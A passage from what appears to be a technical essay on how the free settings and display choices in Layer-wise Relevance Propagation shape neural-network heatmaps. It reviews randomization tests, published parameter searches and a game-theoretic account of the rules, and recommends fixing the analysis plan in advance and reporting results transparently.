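|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50, 0.50, −1.00 | 2.18 | 2,418 times |
| 1 | 1.00, 0.33, −0.33 | 1.15 | 4.2 times |
| 10 | 0.79, 0.26, −0.05 | 0.73 | 0.04 times |
| → ∞ | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.66 | 0.02 times |

With only positive shares, every layer averages the relevance it receives. After enough layers, the result is almost the same whatever pattern came in, so the weights of the later layers, which determined that pattern, have little effect on it. Negative shares preserve the differences between patterns, but at γ = 0 they also amplify noise. Raising γ weakens the negative shares and so removes both noise and information about the class.

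In the example, three layers with γ = 10 preserve 39% of the difference, while ten preserve 4%. The factors will differ in real networks, where weights and activations vary, but the number of layers with a high γ should still matter. High γ in the lowest three convolutions, which Pahde and colleagues found favorable on VGG-13, is therefore less worrying than high γ in every layer. A search that keeps raising γ in every group of layers should include a check that the heatmaps still depend on the class and on the later weights.

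#### The dispute over the test

Binder and colleagues argue that the randomization test cannot be used to rank explanation methods. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values during the backward pass, and several versions of LRP do worse on this test than plain gradients. But they clearly outperformed plain gradients in the occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet images.

One reason is the similarity measure. The usual choice, structural similarity, contains this factor for each pair of patches $A$ and $B$ from the two heatmaps:

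$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. The factor is 1 for identical patches and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Since low similarity counts as good, a method that produces random noise each time scores nearly perfectly. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps explain why they score well.

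The other reason is that a partly randomized network still shares much with the original. If a pixel doesn't affect the output of the untouched lower layers, no set of weights above them can make it relevant. Strongly active neurons also tend to remain important. Binder and colleagues prove that if one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a randomly weighted sum. In ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals after one late convolution was given random weights, because a shortcut connection carries the signal around that convolution, so a faithful heatmap should barely change.

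These arguments do not justify a heatmap that is completely unaffected by the later layers. Binder and colleagues accept that random weights should change a heatmap, and they recommend the test only as a yes-or-no check.

Arras and colleagues respond to Sixt's finding by pointing out that LRP heatmaps highlighted the object the question was about in their 12-layer network. They suspect that heatmaps losing their dependence on the output matters only in much deeper networks. But highlighting the right object does not prove that a heatmap depends on the output. When Pahde and colleagues applied the same LRP rules to the same type of network, heatmaps for different answers had a similarity of 0.98 to 1.00. The question is an input to the network and changes its activations, so the relevance can reach the right object even if the choice of answer hardly affects it. CLEVR-XAI can therefore give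 a high score to a configuration that would be useless for comparing two classes.

#### Using the test on a tuned configuration

The user can randomize the fully connected layers, confirm that the network's class scores have changed, and compare the signed heatmaps from before and after. Signs matter because taking absolute values can make heatmaps look more alike. According to Binder and colleagues, earlier work found that Integrated Gradients failed this test with absolute values but passed it with signed ones.

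A configuration fails if the correlation stays close to 1 and passes if it falls clearly below 1, but a fall to 0.3 is no better than a fall to 0.6. This similarity is unsuitable as a score for the search to optimize, because the search could lower it by making the heatmaps noisier. The random logit test is also useful because it leaves the network intact. A configuration that fails both tests needs a lower γ, first in the classifier, where γ had the strongest effect on class dependence in the VGG-13 grid.

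### Which checks the published searches made

The largest LRP grid and the evolutionary search report only some of these checks:

| Check | VGG-13 grid, Pahde and colleagues | EVO-LRP, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New images | Not reported | Unclear |
| Scores beyond the optimized one | Five properties for every configuration | Not reported |
| Another replacement | Not reported | Not reported |
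| Standard composite | On other networks only | LRP-0 only |
| Random configurations | Averages over the whole grid | Not reported |
| Known answer | CLEVR-XAI, for presets only | Not reported |
| Leave-one-out | Not reported | Not reported |
| Random weights | Random logit test instead | Not reported |

Other searches included some of these comparisons. Hatefi and colleagues scored an existing composite alongside their tuned configuration. Bermúdez Schettino compared the winning heatmaps with those of the original preset and used random flipping as a control.

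Pahde and colleagues wanted to show that the settings matter rather than to recommend one configuration, so they had less need to validate the one that scored best. They also had most of what a stronger test requires. The CLEVR-XAI network has a block of four convolutions followed by blocks of four and three fully connected layers. Trying their six values of γ in each block would take only 216 configurations and would show whether those that score best on region perturbation also highlight the right object.

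## How far the free choices let a practitioner get the expected map

A practitioner who expects a network to recognize horses by the animal itself can get a heatmap that highlights the animal by trying settings until one looks right, or by searching for the configuration with the best localization score. That score is higher when relevance falls on the animal, whether or not the network relies on it. A practitioner can do either in good faith, and neither changes the network or the image. *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (Dombrowski et al., 2019) studies a different problem, deliberate manipulation, in which someone alters an image almost invisibly so that its heatmap shows a pattern they chose.

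### Choosing by eye

Early guidance on LRP openly relied on visual judgment. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) notes that users typically select α and ε so that heatmaps "have the desired quality", and that the best values differ between networks and datasets. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) recommends switching from α = 1 to α = 2 if heatmaps are too diffuse, and using pixel flipping to choose among more rules if neither setting is satisfactory. The advice to change α treats a diffuse heatmap as a fault of the settings, although the network may be using evidence from all over the image.

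*A Visual Designer of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation Models* (Huang, Jamonnak and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that lets the user divide a network into segments, set a rule for each segment with sliders, and compare the resulting heatmaps side by side. One formula with ten parameters covers the common rules, so a user with four segments has 40 numbers to adjust.

Their main example is a photograph of a barn by a lake, with horses that VGG-16 mistakes for oxen. They compared five configurations on the classes "barn" and "ox":

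| Configuration | Rules, from input to output | Their judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | LRP-γ in layers 1–10, then LRP-0 | No meaningful explanation of either class |
| 2 | LRP-γ in layers 1–30, then LRP-0 | Very good |
| 3 | LRP-γ, LRP-ε, LRP-γ | Does not separate the two classes |
| 4 | LRP-γ, LRP-ε, LRP-0 | Very good |
| 5 | Like 4, with a custom rule added | More positive relevance than 4 |

They had a good reason to reject configuration 3, because it highlighted both the barn and the horses whichever class it explained. The random logit test measures this fault. Their reason for rejecting configuration 1 is weaker. Its heatmaps may well have been noisy, since LRP-0 covered most of the layers, but requiring a recognizable barn would also rule out a faithful heatmap of a network that identifies barns by their surroundings.

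The tool also lets the user erase part of the picture and see the new prediction. Erasing the pond removed "boathouse", originally the second most likely class, from the top predictions, so the network had used the water for at least one class. This test doesn't use a heatmap, so the user can check an expectation independently of the LRP settings.

In the tool's evaluation, four doctoral students new to LRP looked for settings that clearly showed the features behind a prediction. Four experienced users tried to design a configuration that gave better results than the popular ones. The paper gives no numerical standard for either task and leaves such metrics to future work, so "better" presumably meant that the participants preferred the resulting heatmaps.

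People often prefer explanations that match their expectations. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) showed 25 people pairs of explanations for a neural network's predictions about criminal defendants. When participants saw a disagreement between two explanations, they said which one they would rely on and why. In 32% of the answers, the reason was that the chosen explanation matched their intuition better.

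In a separate set of interviews, a data scientist described two explanations of a loan denial, one in which a bankruptcy counted toward the denial and one in which it counted against the denial. They said the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. Anyone who judges predictions this way and also picks the explanation by how plausible it seems will end up trusting the network because of an assumption they already held.

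### Choices outside the propagation rules

A user who has fixed every rule and value still has to make several choices that affect the picture. Here is a modest set of options:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Original or canonized | 2 |
| Output to explain | Class score, its lead over the runner-up, or its difference from the average class | 3 |
| Pooling of color channels | Sum, largest absolute value, or sum of squared positive values | 3 |
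| Clipping of extreme values | None, 1% or 5% | 3 |
| Color scale | Both signs, positive values only, or absolute values | 3 |

These options can be combined in 162 ways. With the 1,296 combinations of γ in the VGG-13 grid, that makes 209,952 possible pictures of a single prediction. Many would look nearly the same, but a reader who sees only one can't tell how many others the practitioner tried.

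Some of these choices have better reasons than others. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) favors summing over the color channels because the result is the pixel's total relevance. Squared values no longer add up to the network's output. The choice of color scale is mostly about legibility, but it can change what the map appears to show. Suppose the strongest pixel on a horse has a relevance of 10, the strongest on a watermark has 4, and one stray pixel has 40. If full color stands for 40, the horse appears at 25% intensity and the watermark at 10%, which is easy to miss. Clipping at 10 raises them to 100% and 40%, and clipping at 4 shows both at 100%.

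Bermúdez Schettino saw a similar effect when testing LRP code without a proper stabilizer. Some heatmaps contained patches with relevance several orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and the plotting settings affected how visible these patches were. The thesis concludes that interpretation of results can vary strongly with how the user displays them.

Optimizing a score does little to limit these display choices, because users normally compute pixel flipping from the relevance values before they choose the colors. A paper can therefore show the heatmap from the same best-scoring configuration with or without its negative relevance.

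### How much heatmaps vary

Studies of other explanation methods show that settings can matter a great deal. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, varied the settings of four methods on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. For LIME, a new random seed alone changed the heatmap. For ordinary networks, the localization score of an image's heatmap had a standard deviation of about half its mean across the tested settings. Dataset averages did not reveal this sensitivity, so a stable average score in a grid search does not guarantee a stable heatmap for a particular image.

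Heatmaps that look alike can also score differently. For a method that slides a gray patch over the image, changing the patch's width by one pixel left the heatmaps almost identical, but their localization scores varied by about 10% of the mean.

Bansal and colleagues also found that cleaner heatmaps hid part of the difference between two networks. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to resist adversarial noise. The average similarity between the two networks' gradient heatmaps was 0.239. They then made the ordinary network's heatmaps with Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as a very high γ does, and the similarity rose to 0.377.

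Krishna and colleagues compared six methods. None was called LRP, but one of them, Gradient×Input, gives the same heatmap as LRP-0 in a ReLU network. On a ResNet-18, the pixel rankings of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001. LIME and KernelSHAP, which assign relevance to whole segments of the image, had a correlation of 0.90. Some of this gap may come from other differences between the methods rather than from using segments instead of pixels, but it is a reason to compare LRP heatmaps by patch as well as by pixel.

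One of their measures suits LRP configurations well. Feature agreement is the fraction of the $k$ strongest features that two explanations share:

$$\text{FA}(A,B) = \frac{|T_k(A) \cap T_k(B)|}{k}$$

Here $T_k$ contains the $k$ features with the largest absolute relevance. For the neuron with contributions 4, −3 and 1, LRP-0 ranks the first two inputs highest, while LRP-γ with infinite γ ranks the first and third highest. With $k = 2$, the agreement between the two rules is 0.5.

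*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) tested an LRP composite with γ at 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.25, and a configuration with infinite γ. The higher values localized well on images that combine several classes in a grid. This shows that γ affects where relevance falls, but a localization score does not measure how much the heatmaps differ from one another.

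Two of the published searches suggest that some settings give a practitioner little control over the heatmap. The winning heatmaps in Bermúdez Schettino's search barely differed by eye, but they all came from high-scoring configurations, so the other heatmaps in the grids may have varied more. In exploratory tests, changing γ had the most visible effect, while changes in ε were almost imperceptible. The main exception was a lamp post above a castle, where ε = 1 had a noticeable effect. So heatmaps that look the same overall can still differ on a small object that matters to the user.

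The LRP-ε heatmaps of Zhang and colleagues also looked similar whichever score the search optimized, but their alpha-beta heatmaps highlighted broad regions when tuned for faithfulness or sensitivity and outlines when tuned for sparseness. A user who expects a network to recognize objects by their contours could therefore get a heatmap that supports this expectation by optimizing sparseness. Both studies relied on visual comparison of a few examples, so they are better evidence about the overall look of heatmaps than about small details.

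### What the network fixes

The limits on what a user can obtain come largely from the forward pass. It determines every activation and contribution before LRP begins, and changing the LRP settings does not alter them. Consider a neuron $k$ without a bias, with positive contributions that add up to $P_k$ and negative ones of total size $N_k$. LRP-0, LRP-γ and the alpha-beta rule all pass relevance to input $j$ in the form:

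$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \left((1+s_k)\,\frac{z_{jk}^+}{P_k} - s_k\,\frac{|z_{jk}^-|}{N_k}\right) R_k$$

The setting changes only $s_k$, because the two fractions come from the forward pass and conservation requires the two multipliers to differ by 1. For the alpha-beta rule, $s_k$ is β. For LRP-γ, it is $N_k/((1+\gamma)P_k - N_k)$, which gives LRP-0 when γ = 0. These rules give no relevance to an inactive neuron, whatever the setting.

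If a neuron that detects horses contributes 3 to a class score and one that detects grass contributes 2, any of these rules gives them relevance in a ratio of 3 to 2. If each neuron depends only on its own region of the image and nothing absorbs relevance on the way down, conservation keeps the regional totals in that ratio. The settings in lower layers can then sharpen or scatter relevance within each region, but can't move it from the grass to the horse. This holds even if a lower layer uses the flat rule, which replaces the fractions with equal shares.

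Real networks are less restrictive because neurons near the output often respond to large, overlapping areas, and the settings in lower layers affect which part of such an area gets the relevance. Biases and ε can also absorb more relevance on one path than on another, which is how a large ε hid the watermark in the earlier example. Users can rarely produce a heatmap of their own design, but they can make the heatmap smoother, remove its negative relevance, make it less dependent on the class, and sometimes suppress a weakly activated feature.

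### Whether different settings answer different questions

One defense of this freedom is that two different heatmaps can both be right if they answer different questions. *Playing the Network Backward* (Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues, 2026) makes this idea precise by describing the backward pass as a game between two players.

The game starts at the output and moves toward the pixels. At each active neuron, it branches into positive and negative contributions, and the turn passes to the opponent on the negative branch. The current player then moves to an input with probability proportional to the size of that input's contribution. α and β set the weights of the two branches. A pixel's relevance is the network's output multiplied by the difference between the weight of the paths that reach the pixel on the first player's turn and the weight of those that reach it on the opponent's turn.

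For the neuron with contributions 4, −3 and 1, the positive branch leads to the first input 80% of the time and to the third 20% of the time. The negative branch always leads to the second. If the neuron has a relevance of 2, and α = 2 and β = 1, the inputs get 2 × 2 × 0.8 = 3.2, −1 × 2 × 1 = −2 and 2 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.8, as the alpha-beta rule prescribes. The stabilizer ε becomes an option to leave the game, which in this version applies to each branch separately. With ε = 0.5, the players leave on 0.5/5.5, or 9%, of positive moves and 0.5/3.5, or 14%, of negative ones.

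Zimmermann and colleagues proved that this game reproduces the alpha-beta rule exactly on ReLU networks. With β = 0, the opponent never gets a turn, and the heatmap shows which pixels supported the output through an unbroken chain of positive contributions. With β = 1, it also shows opposing evidence. A user can reasonably want either heatmap, so the account justifies having more than one setting.

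*Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges that a network's architecture does not determine a single game, so the choice has to depend on the user's purpose. That does not justify choosing the question after seeing the heatmaps. For example, a radiologist might expect a network to rely on a tumor. With β = 1, the heatmap shows strong negative relevance on a text label in the corner of the scan, and with β = 0 the label disappears. If the radiologist then decides that the question was about supporting evidence all along, neither heatmap could have counted as evidence against the expectation.

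A heatmap that shows the expected result is weaker evidence if the user tried several settings to get it. Suppose the network does not rely on the tumor, but each of ten settings has a 10% chance of producing a heatmap that suggests it does. A user who fixed one setting in advance would have a 10% chance of getting such a heatmap. A user who tried all ten would have a 65% chance of getting at least one if the results were independent. Heatmaps of the same network tend to resemble one another, so the actual chance would probably be between 10% and 65%.

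The account also explains some settings better than others. A practitioner's purpose can be a reason to choose β = 0 over β = 1, but it is rarely a reason to choose ε = 0.3 over ε = 0.25. The theorem does not cover the LRP-γ rule, which several of the published searches tuned.

The experiments in the paper show what can happen when the target is a heatmap on the object. Zimmermann and colleagues added settings that ordinary LRP lacks. One is a temperature, which raises each contribution to the power 1/τ before the players choose. With τ = 0.5, the chances of 80% and 20% become 94% and 6%, which concentrates relevance on the strongest inputs. The following results are for the transformer ViT-B/16:

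| Configuration | Localization (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game with α = 2, β = 1, untuned | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Game tuned for localization | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |

Tuning that moved relevance onto the objects made the pixel flipping score worse than no tuning. Tuning for faithfulness instead improved the score to 6.78. Zimmermann and colleagues note that sharper heatmaps can leave out evidence the network uses from outside the object. A practitioner who expected the network to rely on the object would find the object-focused heatmaps the most convincing, although they scored worst on pixel flipping.

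### Reporting a heatmap without choosing it afterwards

For a heatmap to count as evidence, the user should write down the question, the score, the search space and the display settings before looking at any results. The plan should also state which images the heatmaps will explain and how close to the best score a configuration must be to qualify as near-best, such as within 0.01 AOPC.

Zimmermann and colleagues set a useful precedent. They tried 2,021 configurations across all their methods on 50 images. For each method, they selected one configuration by localization and another by faithfulness, then scored both once on 565 other images. They also reported results for the untuned version of the game, so readers can see what tuning improved and what it made worse.

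After the search, the user should publish every configuration's scores. A grid of 1,296 configurations with five scores each fits in a small file. With these scores, readers can check whether the chosen configuration is typical of those that scored well, and someone with a different purpose can pick another.

The user should also show heatmaps from several near-best configurations. The top five may be neighbors in the grid and look almost identical, so showing the winner and the four near-best configurations with the lowest feature agreement with it is more informative. All five heatmaps need the same pooling, clipping and color scale. For a claim about a particular region, it also helps to report the range of its relevance share over all near-best configurations. "Between 35% and 80% of the relevance is on the horse" is a weaker claim than "80%", but it shows how much the share depends on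 the settings.

Finally, the user can mark where the heatmaps agree. For $M$ heatmaps, let $T_m$ be the set of the $K$ most relevant patches in heatmap $m$. The agreement on patch $i$ is the fraction of heatmaps that include it:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\,i \in T_m\,]$$

Suppose a user makes five heatmaps of a photograph of a horse, each with a different configuration, and marks the top 20 of 196 patches in each. Eleven patches on the head are marked in all five heatmaps, several on the legs in two or three, and one on a watermark in only one. The user can then report that the head is important under all five configurations, but that the importance of the legs depends on which one is used.

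Agreement does not prove that the region matters to the network, because near-best configurations can share a fault. If configurations with a large ε scored higher, all five may have suppressed the watermark. Adding a standard composite chosen in advance helps, as does covering disputed regions and recording the output. If covering the watermark lowers the output more than covering the head, the user should report that result next to the heatmaps, even if all of them highlight the head.
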